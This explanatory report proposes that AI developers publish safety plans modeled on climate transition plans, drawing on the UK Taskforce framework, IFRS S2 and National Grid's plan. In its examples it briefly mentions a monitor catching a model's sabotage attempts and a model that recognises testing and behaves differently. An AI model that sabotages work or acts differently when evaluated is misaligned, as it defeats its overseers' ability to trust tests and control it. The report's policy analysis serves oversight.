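# Climate transition plan disclosure as a model for published AI safety plans

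## Background: climate transition plans and AI safety documents

A climate transition plan is the part of a company's strategy that sets out its targets, actions and resources for moving to a lower-carbon economy. Investors and governments took up the idea in the early 2020s, and some financial authorities now require companies to prepare and disclose these plans. A plan lets outsiders judge whether a company's climate promises are realistic and later check whether the company is keeping them.

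Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make public promises about the future. They say they will keep much more powerful models safe, often with methods that nobody has yet worked out. The question is whether they should publish safety plans modeled on climate transition plans. These would state what safety work the developers intend to complete, by when and under what conditions, and how anyone would check their progress.

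### Why investors and governments asked for plans

A company reaches "net zero" when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits. Net-zero pledges spread quickly. Climate Action 100+, a network of institutional investors, surveyed 159 of the world's biggest corporate emitters. Quartz reported that three-quarters had committed to net zero by 2050 for at least some of their emissions, up from 52% in March 2021. Half left their customers' and suppliers' emissions out of their targets, though these make up most of the total for many firms.

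A pledge for 2050 requires very little of a company in the year it makes it. As Capital Monitor pointed out, most of the executives and directors who sign one will have left long before it falls due, so it is hard to hold anyone to account. Some institutions concluded that they should promise less. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had set no net-zero target at the time, and a consultant to the country's central bank warned that a long-term goal without a stated plan for reaching it could cause reputational damage.

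Researchers who reviewed corporate net-zero pledges found most of them weak. Goering, in *Net-zero climate plans from top firms lack credible detail*, described a review of 25 large companies whose promises would cut emissions by 40% on average at best. The reviewers gave only one, the shipping firm Maersk, a rating as high as "reasonable integrity". The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reported that 246 of 702 corporate targets (35%) met the minimum conditions of a UN-backed campaign, which include a published plan, immediate cuts and yearly reporting. McKenna (2022), who chaired the UN's expert group on net-zero commitments, wrote that "a pledge without a plan is meaningless". Richard Black, a net-zero specialist at Imperial College London, had told Goering (2021) that the alternative was to start cutting fossil fuel use immediately, set tough targets well before 2050, and report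 on progress every year.

Investors had a financial reason to want more than a pledge. Two companies can make the same pledge when only one of them has budgeted for new equipment, and shareholders can't tell them apart from the pledge alone. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, argues in *The Relevance of Transition Plans for Financial Stability* (2025) that better forward-looking information could help markets price companies and help authorities see climate risks building up across the financial system. Some governments also use the planning process to push companies towards national climate goals. The UK set up a Transition Plan Taskforce in 2022 to work out what a good plan should disclose.

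The board cautioned that only a limited group of firms had transition plans, that the plans differed widely in format and method, and that ways of checking their reliability were still emerging.

### The parts of a plan

Four terms recur in climate plans and also apply to AI safety plans. A *target* is a stated outcome with a measure and a date. A *milestone* is a result due before the target date that shows whether the plan is on course. A *key assumption* is a belief about the future that the plan relies on, such as how fast a technology will develop. A *dependency* is a condition that must hold for the company to carry out the plan, and it is often outside the company's control.

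Take an invented steelmaker. Its furnaces use coke, a fuel made from coal, to strip the oxygen from iron ore, and this gives off carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can do the same job and leaves water instead. The company's plan might contain:

- a target: emissions 80% below their 2025 level by 2040
- a milestone: the first hydrogen furnace running by the end of 2030
- a key assumption: hydrogen made with renewable electricity costs $2 a kilogram by 2029
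- a dependency: another firm builds a pipeline to the steelworks

Suppose it is 2028, hydrogen costs $5 and nobody has started on the pipeline. The company has not missed a milestone yet, since the first is two years away. But a reader of the plan can already see that the furnace is in trouble and can ask the company what it intends to do. If the company had published only its 2040 target, the same reader might have waited another decade to find out.

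Assumptions and dependencies overlap, and cheap hydrogen could be listed as either. The company makes a forecast if it writes that it assumes a price of $2. Writing that the furnace will not open at a higher price also tells readers what happens if the forecast is wrong, which is usually more useful.

The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition* (2025) gives many examples of assumptions and dependencies. The foundation oversees international accounting standards and IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard. The examples of assumptions include how fast electricity grids will decarbonise and how much vital technologies will cost. The guidance suggests that companies give the period over which they expect an assumption to come true. The examples of dependencies include a workforce able to carry out the changes, a water supply, and any emissions-removal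 technology the company needs to meet its target. The guidance also allows a company to describe its next few years in more detail than the decades after them.

### What AI developers publish today

The best-known AI safety documents are safety frameworks, published policies in which developers explain how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they apply at each capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the history of these frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

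Twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not published one by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve frameworks in September 2026.

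Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR catalogued, has two levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, for example by giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

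This structure does not include a schedule. A framework like OpenAI's ties safeguards to what a model can do, and a model might reach the threshold next month or in three years. The developer states which safeguards must be in place at that point, but not when it expects to have them or what research has to succeed first. METR lists nine elements that frameworks commonly share. None is a schedule of safety research, and the one that deals most directly with timing covers how often developers test their models. Magic, a developer of coding models, came closer than most when it committed to build detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying a frontier coding model, but it set no date for that work.

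Frameworks have other weaknesses as guides to what developers will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and judged many of the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that five large developers had since published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth". Developers also revise their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions and found that developers' own accounts of a revision failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one.

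Developers also publish reports on individual models, usually called "system cards" or "model cards". These appear when a model is released and describe what it can do, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. California law now requires something similar. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a large developer's report on a new model must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played in it. Such reports are a good source on the models they cover but contain very little information about the developer's next model.

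Periodic risk reports are newer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Wilson Sonsini (2025), another law firm, explains that California requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Like climate plans, regular reports let readers compare one report with the last. But a climate plan also states in advance where the company means to be by a given date, and AI developers mostly don't publish such targets.

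AI companies have started to set dates for some of their safety work. Anthropic has kept a public list of safety goals, most of them dated, since February 2026. In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no deadlines, but they added some deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to announce "a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for those controls a month later. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. These goals and commitments concern controls that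 companies put on their models, and may or may not cover the research needed to make future controls work.

### Dated goals, preconditions and dependencies

Developers make three kinds of statements about future safety work, which are easy to confuse because they all sound like commitments. For example, a developer might be building a monitor, a second AI system that watches its main model for signs of sabotage.

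An AI developer might set a dated goal, such as "By July 2027 our monitor will catch 95% of the sabotage attempts in our test set." On 1 August, anyone who can see the test result will know whether the developer met the goal. But the goal doesn't limit anything else the developer does. If the monitor catches only 70%, the developer has missed its goal but can still train a more capable model that autumn.

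A precondition is a safety result that must be in place before a developer trains or deploys a more capable model, as in "We will not train a more capable model before the monitor catches 95%." It has no date, so the developer can't miss a deadline, but if the research is slow, the next model has to wait. That delay gives the developer a reason to make the test easier, or to drop the condition when waiting becomes expensive.

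A developer states a dependency when it writes, "We will delay our next model by six months only if our two closest rivals delay theirs." If the rivals do not delay, the developer can proceed without breaking its promise. A reader would want to know who decides whether the rivals have delayed, and what the developer will do if they have not.

Real statements often mix these types. "We aim to finish the monitor by July if we can get enough computing power" looks like a dated goal, but its value depends on the condition about computing power. The if-then rules in safety frameworks are preconditions that take effect after a trigger. Once a model can do X, the developer may not release it until safeguard Y is in place.

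Preconditions matter more in AI safety plans than in climate transition plans. If a steelmaker's hydrogen furnace is late, its coal furnace keeps running, so the delay means more emissions. If an AI developer makes its next model conditional on a safety result, a delay in the research also delays the risk. Without that condition, the risky activity continues while the safety work is late, as it does for the steelmaker.

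### Why the climate case is a candidate model

In both climate transition plans and AI safety documents, a company promises a distant result that depends on unproven technology and on the conduct of others. The company also knows far more than the people who have to judge it. California's AI law already works with that imbalance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. Transition plans take much the same approach to future results, and they have existed long enough to have standard terms and a record of met and missed targets.

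Climate transition plans are a far from perfect model for AI safety plans, partly because they look decades ahead, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months. Measurement is the larger difficulty. Companies count emissions in tonnes, using methods that outsiders can repeat. AI safety has no such unit, and the meaning of a figure such as "95% of sabotage attempts" depends on the choices of whoever wrote the test set. A developer could copy the form of a transition plan exactly, with a date for every milestone, and readers could still be unable to tell whether it had reached any of them.

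## The UK Transition Plan Taskforce's 2023 framework

The UK Transition Plan Taskforce spent two years working out what a company should put in a transition plan, and its framework goes into far more detail than the four basic terms of target, milestone, assumption and dependency. Much of it could apply to AI safety plans with little change. The exceptions are mostly the parts that depend on outside benchmarks, which climate policy has but AI safety lacks.

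### Origins and handover

At the COP26 climate summit in 2021, the British government promised to make the UK the first financial centre aligned with net zero. The Treasury launched the Taskforce on 25 April 2022 as part of that promise. E3G's *HM Treasury launches UK Transition Plan Taskforce* names the first co-chairs as John Glen, a Treasury minister, and Amanda Blanc, chief executive of the insurer Aviva. E3G, a climate think tank, ran the secretariat with the UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment.

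The Transition Plan Taskforce's *Disclosure Framework* (2023) drew contributors from companies that would have to write plans, including Unilever, Diageo and the energy company SSE, and from investors that would read them, such as the Church of England Pensions Board. The campaign groups ShareAction and WWF took part, and the Bank of England sent an observer. An official from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, co-chaired the drafting group.

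When the Taskforce launched, E3G expected the government to make large companies and some financial firms publish transition plans from 2023. By the time the framework appeared, the government had promised only to consult on making the largest companies disclose their plans "if they have them".

The Taskforce published its final framework on 9 October 2023. It also released guidance on interpreting the recommendations, practical planning and legal questions, along with a summary of suitable measures for 40 sectors (IAS Plus, *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance*, 2023). Longer guides for particular industries followed in April 2024.

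The IFRS Foundation took over the disclosure material in June 2024. The Foundation's *ISSB delivers further harmonisation of the sustainability disclosure landscape* (2024) said the Foundation would use the material to teach companies how to apply IFRS S2 without changing its requirements. The Taskforce closed on 31 October 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TPT concludes its work* (2024). In June 2025, the Foundation published guidance based on the Taskforce's work, and Germany's accounting standards body, the DRSC (2025), confirmed that the guidance does not amend IFRS S2.

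### Principles, elements and sub-elements

The Taskforce based its framework on three principles. *Ambition* means that a plan should reflect the urgency of climate change and take account of the wider economy as well as the company's own emissions. *Action* means turning that ambition into concrete steps with resources behind them. *Accountability* covers governance and regular reporting. The Taskforce put these principles into practice through five elements, which it divided into 19 sub-elements.

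| Principle | Element | Sub-elements |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 1. Foundations | 1.1 Strategic ambition; 1.2 Business model and value chain; 1.3 Key assumptions and external factors |
| Action | 2. Implementation strategy | 2.1 Business operations; 2.2 Goods and services sold; 2.3 Policies and conditions; 2.4 Financial planning |
| Action | 3. Engagement strategy | 3.1 Value chain; 3.2 Industry; 3.3 Government, public sector, communities and civil society |
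| Accountability | 4. Metrics and targets | 4.1 Governance, engagement, business and operational; 4.2 Financial; 4.3 Greenhouse gases; 4.4 Carbon credits |
| Accountability | 5. Governance | 5.1 Board oversight and reporting; 5.2 Management roles; 5.3 Culture; 5.4 Incentives and pay; 5.5 Skills and training |

The framework is voluntary. The Taskforce used "shall" for disclosures that every good plan should include if they are material. Information is material if omitting it could reasonably influence the decisions of investors and lenders. That test would fit AI safety plans less well, because a delay in safety research could matter greatly to the public but very little to a developer's shareholders. The Taskforce partly addressed the same problem by recommending a standalone plan, in which companies can include information needed by readers other than investors and lenders.

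### What a company discloses

Under *strategic ambition* (1.1), a company states its objectives for cutting emissions, coping with a changing climate and helping the wider economy decarbonise. The emissions objectives cover Scope 1 (the company's own plants and vehicles), Scope 2 (the electricity and heat it buys) and Scope 3 (its suppliers and customers). The Taskforce included the wider economy because a company can improve its own figures without reducing total emissions. For example, a company that sells a coal plant reports lower emissions even if the plant keeps running under a new owner, which the Taskforce calls "paper decarbonisation".

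The company also names any outside benchmarks it has followed, such as national commitments or scientific pathways. It lists its targets and milestones and says what it means by short, medium and long term. The Taskforce recommends that "short term" mean no more than three years.

*Key assumptions and external factors* (1.3) is the sub-element closest to the problem of AI safety research. The company sets out what changes it expects in areas such as government policy, technology, prices and customer demand, when it expects them, and how they affect its ambition. One purpose is to expose "greenwishing", the Taskforce's word for relying on optimistic forecasts about new technology instead of acting now. An AI developer that put off safety research because it expected future models to do the work would be relying on a similar forecast.

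In its guidance, *Explore the Disclosure Recommendations* (2024), the Taskforce calls it "critical" that readers understand what happens to a plan if its assumptions fail. But it had already dropped its most informative requirement on this point, which was that companies publish the results of a sensitivity analysis showing how the plan would fare if its central assumptions turned out wrong. The requirement appeared in the November 2022 draft, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) reports that the Taskforce removed it after companies raised concerns about implementation. Companies should still do the analysis, but they no longer have to publish the results.

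The *implementation strategy* (2.1 to 2.4) covers what the company will do in the short, medium and long term, with timelines for changes to its operations, such as closing a plant or retraining staff, and to what it sells. Policies and conditions (2.3) are internal rules, like a bank's limits on lending to heavy emitters. They resemble the if-then rules in AI safety frameworks, except that in a transition plan they accompany a schedule of work.

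Under financial planning (2.4), the company explains how it is resourcing the plan and how the plan will affect its finances. It can leave out figures that would be too uncertain to be useful, or that it lacks the skills to produce, but it has to explain why. An AI developer could similarly report the staff and computing power it had set aside for safety research.

Companies also depend on other people, so the Taskforce asks them to describe their dealings with *industry* (3.2) and with *government and civil society* (3.3). A company lists its trade body memberships and the steps it takes to limit any of those bodies' activities that conflict with its plan. It also discloses its direct and indirect engagement with government. Similar disclosures would be useful in AI, where a developer might publish a safety plan while supporting an industry group that opposes safety legislation.

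The most precise rules concern *metrics and targets* (4.1 to 4.3). For each target, the company discloses, among other things:

- "the metric used to set the target"
- the part of the business it applies to
- "the period over which the target applies"
- "the base period and value from which progress is measured"
- "any milestones or interim targets"
- for a numerical target, whether it is absolute or an intensity target

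An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, so a fast-growing company can meet an intensity target even as its total emissions rise. A company also says whether a third party has validated its target and how it monitors progress.

It then reports its performance "on at least an annual basis". Each report covers trends, how far the measurements rely on estimates, and "any revisions to the target and explanation for those revisions". AI developers could adopt that last item immediately, given that Zhu found their own accounts of revised safety frameworks omitted many material changes.

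The company updates the standalone plan when it changes significantly or, "at the latest, every three years". SSE's *Net Zero Transition Report 2024* (2024) ties the review of its plan, first published in 2022, to this cycle. Three years is reasonable for an electricity company whose power stations last for decades, but a frontier AI developer would need to update its plan much more often.

Under *board oversight* (5.1), the company identifies who is responsible for the plan, how often they hear about it and how they weigh it in major decisions. Under *incentives and pay* (5.4), it explains whether executives' pay depends on the plan. It may also give the share of their total pay at stake, which would let readers judge whether the incentive is more than a token one.

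### A worked example: National Grid

National Grid runs electricity networks in Britain and electricity and gas networks in the north-eastern United States. It also owns oil- and gas-fired power stations on Long Island. The company said it had aligned its *Climate Transition Plan 2023/24* (2024) with the Taskforce's guidance "as closely as possible". Its emissions that year were about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 60% of which came from the energy it sold to customers.

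**Emissions targets (4.3).** National Grid aims to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 60% by 2030/31, and its Scope 3 emissions, excluding the electricity it sells, by 37.5% by 2033/34. Both are absolute cuts from a 2018/19 baseline. It also aims to reach net zero by 2050. The Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body, approved the two nearer targets.

The plan introduces its near-term targets as aligned with limiting warming to 1.5°C, but a footnote puts the Scope 3 target on a weaker "well below 2°C" pathway. The company couldn't get its 2050 target validated, partly because the initiative had no pathway for heating.

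The timing is also hard to judge. National Grid expects its American customers to keep using gas for some years, and warns that it may see no measurable reductions until the end of the decade or the early 2030s. The gas it sells accounts for 64% of its Scope 3 emissions. If those emissions were still flat in 2028, a reader could not tell from the total whether the plan was failing or on schedule. A milestone for something that has to change earlier, such as the number of homes switching to electric heating, would be more informative.

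**Assumptions and external factors (1.3).** National Grid is unusually open about its assumptions. It models three futures: one where nearly everything runs on electricity, one that mixes electricity with low-carbon gas, and one where governments and builders fall behind. It says that it would miss targets in some of them, and that in the third, emissions from the gas it sells could rise. It also explains how little it controls. Power generation and the electricity lost in its cables each account for 40% of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the emissions from lost electricity depend mainly on how other companies generate their power.

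In its section on dependencies, National Grid names regulatory funding and planning reform as conditions and warns that delay "will impact our ability to achieve our targets". It doesn't say how much of the 60% cut would be lost, by when it needs a decision from regulators, or what it would do if they refused. The sensitivity analysis in the Taskforce's draft would have brought out this kind of information.

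**Business operations (2.1).** The company gives its firmest details about sulphur hexafluoride, a very potent greenhouse gas that insulates electrical equipment. It has spent £1.2 million on finding and repairing leaks in the UK and hired three engineers for similar work in the US. It is testing six circuit breakers that don't use the gas and has ordered over 100 more. It also acknowledges that alternatives for the highest voltages are still in development. This is a useful model for a safety plan because it separates work that needs money from work that still needs research.

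But this gas makes up only 4% of Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Power generation accounts for ten times as much, and that part of the plan is harder to follow. National Grid promises that by 2030/31 it will emit 90% less per unit of electricity it generates. It expects other companies' wind and solar farms to displace its plants, and thinks it may retire 350 to 400 megawatts of its 3,800-megawatt capacity by 2030. Running an oil or gas plant for fewer hours reduces its total emissions but does little to reduce its emissions per unit. The chapter on power generation doesn't explain how the company would achieve the 90% cut.

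**Engagement with government (3.3).** National Grid lists the policies it wants, including faster planning approval in the UK and support for hydrogen in the US. The list is specific enough for readers to see whether governments have acted. National Grid doesn't rank the requests or estimate how much each would reduce emissions. Some of the requests would also protect its existing business, such as rules to ensure that it recovers its investment in the gas network. Readers would need to scrutinize an AI developer's list of policy conditions in the same way, since a request could serve both safety and the developer's commercial position.

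### Criticisms and replies

The framework is long and costly to follow. A company with six targets could have to supply up to ten details about each one, then report on all six every year. The Taskforce conceded that a standalone plan "carries an additional reporting burden" and may repeat parts of the annual report, but argued that a single document makes plans easier to compare and helps readers hold companies to account. It also made the recommendations flexible and did not ask for commercially sensitive information. These choices reduced the burden but also let companies leave out some of the most useful figures. The cost might be easier to justify for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of ordinary companies.

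Critics also point to confusion about what a transition plan is. The term can mean the strategy that managers follow or the document that investors read, and a company can produce the document without changing the strategy. *International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025), a study of 72 financial institutions and 78 industrial companies, found continuing confusion over the form, content and standard of these disclosures. It noted that the Taskforce had set no date for companies to start using its framework, and that no large UK pension fund had published a plan that complied with it. The Taskforce's final report was more positive, calling plans "an indispensable tool" in a passage quoted by the law firm Ashurst.

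Even early adopters use several frameworks at once. National Grid's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) organises its climate disclosures around the recommendations of an older international task force, which the company follows alongside UK listing rules.

The Taskforce treated planning and disclosure as separate jobs. It wrote a guide to the planning process and warned companies not to treat publication as "merely a compliance exercise". The separation became sharper at the handover, when the IFRS Foundation took responsibility only for the disclosure material and said its standards board would not require companies to plan. A few months later, the FRC's *TAC Public Meeting October 2024 Paper 7* (2024) asked a UK advisory committee whether companies needed more guidance on developing plans as well as disclosing them. AI regulators would also have to choose whether to require planning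 or only disclosure. If they required developers to disclose only the safety plans they already had, a developer without one could comply by publishing nothing.

A more serious objection is that the framework has no test of whether a plan is ambitious enough. The Taskforce designed it to suit "a net zero or other climate ambition". A company that aimed to cut its emissions by 10% by 2050 could follow every recommendation and still produce an inadequate plan. The EU's definition of a transition plan, by contrast, refers to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

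The Taskforce replies in its guidance on the recommendations that disclosure lets readers make this judgement themselves. If a company names the outside benchmark it used, readers can see how ambitious the company is and compare it with its peers. This works reasonably well where someone has produced a credible benchmark, as the Science Based Targets initiative has for electricity generation. It works less well for heating, as National Grid found. AI developers have no accepted benchmark for how far safety research should have advanced by a given date or level of capability, so readers could see that a developer's target was clear and measurable without knowing whether it was high enough.

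## IFRS S2 and the rules that adopt it

Countries can write IFRS S2, the IFRS Foundation's climate disclosure standard, into their own rules. The standard requires a company that has a transition plan to disclose information about it, including its key assumptions and dependencies, but does not require a company to have a plan or to publish one.

The UK and the EU both considered going further and requiring companies to adopt transition plans. The EU has since dropped that requirement. The UK's financial regulator has decided that listed companies may omit even the IFRS S2 disclosures if they explain why.

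### Investors as the intended readers

The IFRS Foundation's trustees announced the International Sustainability Standards Board in 2021 to develop a global baseline for investors and financial markets, according to *Sustainability reporting requirements*, a guide from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In June 2023 the board issued IFRS S1, which sets general rules for sustainability reporting, and IFRS S2, which covers climate. Both incorporate the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body that disbanded later that year.

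The board writes for "primary users", meaning existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. A company applying IFRS S2 identifies the climate risks and opportunities that could reasonably affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital, and discloses the material information about them. As in the Taskforce's framework, information is material if it could influence these readers' decisions. The same test applies to information that a company misstates or obscures, so a company may not hide an important disclosure among pages of less important ones.

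A chemical company that expects a carbon tax to raise its costs would have to report that risk. It would have to report the harm its emissions do to farmers in another country only if that harm also affected the company, such as through a lawsuit or lost customers.

A government that adopts IFRS S2 can add requirements for readers other than investors. The IFRS Foundation gives the example of a country that makes companies explain how their emissions targets fit with limiting warming to 1.5°C. An AI regulator could likewise keep the standard's structure but replace the investor test with one based on risks to the public, because the investor test could miss a delay in safety research.

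### The paragraphs on plans and targets

IFRS S2 has a loose definition of a transition plan, which only has to lay out a company's "targets, actions or resources". Because of the "or", a target with no actions or resources behind it could qualify.

Paragraph 14 covers strategy, and paragraphs 33 to 36 cover targets. The table applies them to the invented steelmaker that wants to replace its coal-fuelled furnaces with hydrogen ones.

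| Paragraph | What a company discloses | What the steelmaker might write |
|---|---|---|
| 14(a)(i)–(iii) | Changes to its business model and operations, and its work with suppliers and customers | We will replace our coal furnaces and retrain their crews |
| 14(a)(iv) | Any transition plan it has, including key assumptions and dependencies | We assume hydrogen at $2 a kilogram by 2029 and depend on another firm's pipeline |
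| 14(a)(v) | How it plans to achieve its climate targets | We will convert the oldest furnace first |
| 14(b) | How it is resourcing this work, and plans to | We have funded one furnace out of four |
| 14(c) | Progress on plans it disclosed in earlier periods | We ordered the furnace six months later than planned |
| 33 | Each target's metric, coverage, period, base period and milestones | We will cut emissions 80% from 2025 levels by 2040, with the first hydrogen furnace running by the end of 2030 |
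| 34 | Any third-party validation, how it reviews and monitors the target, and any revisions with reasons | We have moved the 2030 milestone to 2032 because the pipeline is late |
| 35 | Performance against each target, with an analysis of trends | Emissions are 6% below the 2025 level, mostly because we sold less steel |
| 36 | Further details of emissions targets, such as the gases covered and any planned use of carbon credits | The target covers carbon dioxide from our own plants, and we will buy no credits |

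Much of this will be familiar from the Taskforce's framework, which built on IFRS S2. Paragraph 14(c) is the most useful part for following a plan over time. Without it, a company could publish a new plan every year and never mention the old one. Under 14(c), if the steelmaker said in its 2027 report that it would order a furnace in 2028, it has to disclose its progress on that commitment in the next report.

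Paragraph 34 covers changed targets, but these paragraphs contain no similar rule for changed assumptions. The steelmaker could assume $2 hydrogen in one report and $4 in the next, and readers might have to compare the two reports to notice. A rule for AI safety plans would need to cover changed assumptions too, because developers are likely to change theirs often. For example, a developer might assume that its next model will still write out its reasoning in a form people can check, then find a few months later that it doesn't.

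Paragraph 33 also requires a company to explain how the latest international climate agreement has informed each target. Readers can then compare the target with that agreement, even if the company has chosen a weaker goal.

Under paragraph 36, a company with a net emissions target must also disclose its gross target, before carbon credits are subtracted. With only the net target, readers couldn't tell whether the company planned to cut its own emissions or buy credits. A combined safety result can hide a similar difference. If a monitor catches 60% of sabotage attempts and human reviewers catch most of the rest, a developer could report only the combined figure of 95%. Readers would learn more if the developer also reported the monitor's 60%, especially if it planned to cut the number of reviewers.

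On governance, IFRS S2 goes further than the Taskforce by requiring companies to disclose the percentage of executive pay linked to climate in the current period (paragraph 29(g)), which the Taskforce left optional. Paragraph 6 also requires disclosures about oversight, including whether the people in charge consider climate-related trade-offs when they approve major transactions. An AI developer's equivalent would be to state whether its board weighed unfinished safety work before approving a large training run.

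A company can meet these requirements by referring to a separate plan, but it must identify the exact part it is referring to, and the plan must be available at the same time and on the same terms as the rest of the report. AI developers often keep their safety documents on web pages they can edit at any time, so a similar rule for them should probably also require a dated copy.

### Assumptions and dependencies in the 2025 guidance

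In its June 2025 guidance, the IFRS Foundation suggests that a company name its dependencies, the "critical factors and conditions" for carrying out its plan, and describe how it assessed them, including which parts of the business it looked at. The company might also explain how these dependencies changed its objectives or priorities. This explanation is a good test of whether the company takes its list seriously. If the steelmaker names the pipeline as a critical condition but hasn't changed its schedule, budget or choice of site because of it, a reader might doubt that anyone has thought about what happens without the pipeline.

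The guidance groups key assumptions by subject:

- government policy, such as future research subsidies
- the speed at which the wider economy decarbonises
- economic conditions and the company's own finances
- technology
- customer demand
- the reliability of the company's data
- future temperatures and their physical effects
- how well efforts to adapt will work

Data reliability matters more than its place in a long list suggests, because most of a company's other claims rely on its ability to measure its own position. AI developers make a similar assumption when they treat a test as a reliable guide to how a model will behave in use. If a model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently, a good score doesn't mean much. A developer that listed this as a key assumption would show readers that every result in its plan depends on it.

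Some industry-specific examples are more concrete. An electricity generator might disclose its assumptions about equipment supply, permits, grid access, and electricity demand and prices. A mining company that relies on removing carbon dioxide from the air might state how long it assumes the carbon will stay stored.

The guidance introduces most of its suggestions by saying that a company "might determine that it is relevant to disclose" something. IFRS S2 itself requires companies to disclose information about their key assumptions, but they don't have to give a number, a date or an account of what would happen if an assumption failed. For example, "We assume that hydrogen will become affordable" is a key assumption, but nobody could check it in 2029 because it gives no price or date.

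When the IFRS Foundation adapted the Taskforce's work, it also removed advice on how companies should run their businesses, statements tied to one country's policies, and disclosures meant for readers other than investors and creditors. The result is easier to use around the world and fits the board's remit, but it is a weaker guide for AI because an AI regulator would probably want some of what the Foundation removed.

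### Companies with a goal but no plan

IFRS S2 distinguishes a company's climate goal from its transition plan. The guidance calls the goal a "strategic goal", meaning the main objective of the company's transition.

In Case A, a company has a strategic goal but no formal transition plan. It still has to disclose how it is pursuing the goal, which might include changes to its business and efforts to cut emissions. In Case B, a company has both a goal and a plan. It discloses everything that a Case A company would, plus that it has a plan and what the plan's key assumptions and dependencies are. Case B applies whether or not the company publishes the plan.

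Suppose the steelmaker has announced its 2040 target but has only a loose set of projects for meeting it. It would report on the furnace and its budget, but the duty to disclose a plan's assumptions would not apply. But suppose its managers have a confidential 60-page plan that assumes $2 hydrogen. The company would then have to disclose that assumption if it was material, even though the document stayed private.

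Under a rule like IFRS S2, an AI developer could keep its research plan private and still disclose the plan's main assumptions. This would be useful because developers often have good reasons for confidentiality. A full plan could help competitors or show attackers where the defenses are weak.

It also gives companies a reason to keep their planning informal. A developer that wrote a formal safety plan would take on a disclosure duty that a competitor with only informal plans would avoid. The incentive may be weak in climate reporting, because a Case A company still has to explain how it will achieve its targets, and investors can ask about the rest. It could matter more in AI, where developers have strong commercial reasons to say little about future models. A regulator could avoid the problem by attaching the duty to the target instead of the plan. Any developer that announced a dated safety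 goal would then have to disclose what the goal depended on, even if its planning was informal.

### Adoption in the UK

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to make FTSE 100 companies and UK-regulated financial institutions develop and implement credible transition plans in line with the 1.5°C goal. Labour won the election, and in June 2025 the government began consulting on how to do it.

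The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Transition plan requirements consultation* set out two main options: requiring companies to explain why they had not disclosed a plan, or requiring them to develop and disclose one. The department also asked whether the law should require companies to carry out their plans, and whether the plans should align with net zero by 2050. A company could satisfy the first option with a paragraph of explanation. A duty to carry out a plan would be much more demanding, and would raise the question of what happens when a company fails to do so.

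The government also consulted that summer on British versions of IFRS S1 and S2, and published them in February 2026 as the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards. None of the main differences the FCA lists between the British and international versions concerns transition plans. The standards were voluntary at first, and companies could use them "in whole or in part, as they see fit", according to the *Government response to the consultation on UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). The government planned a later consultation on whether company law should require private companies to use them.

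The consultation drew 209 responses. Of the 170 respondents who used the online survey, 49 said they only prepared reports, 27 said they only used them, and 53 said they did both. A consultation on AI safety plans could easily have a similar imbalance, since developers would know what a new rule would cost them and most of the people it protected would never hear about it.

In January 2026 the FCA, which decides what listed companies must report, proposed making the British version of IFRS S2 mandatory for them, except for the rules on suppliers' and customers' emissions. Under the proposal, a listed company with a transition plan would have to disclose the plan's key assumptions and dependencies whenever they were material.

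The FCA proposed that each company state in its annual report whether it had disclosed a transition plan and where readers could find it. A company that had not published a plan would say why. The FCA did not propose making companies write plans, because the government was still deciding whether to require them. Companies with plans "may wish to use" the 2025 guidance when describing them. CGI, a professional body for people who work in corporate governance, similarly thought companies should confirm whether they had a plan without yet having to produce one.

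### The switch to comply or explain

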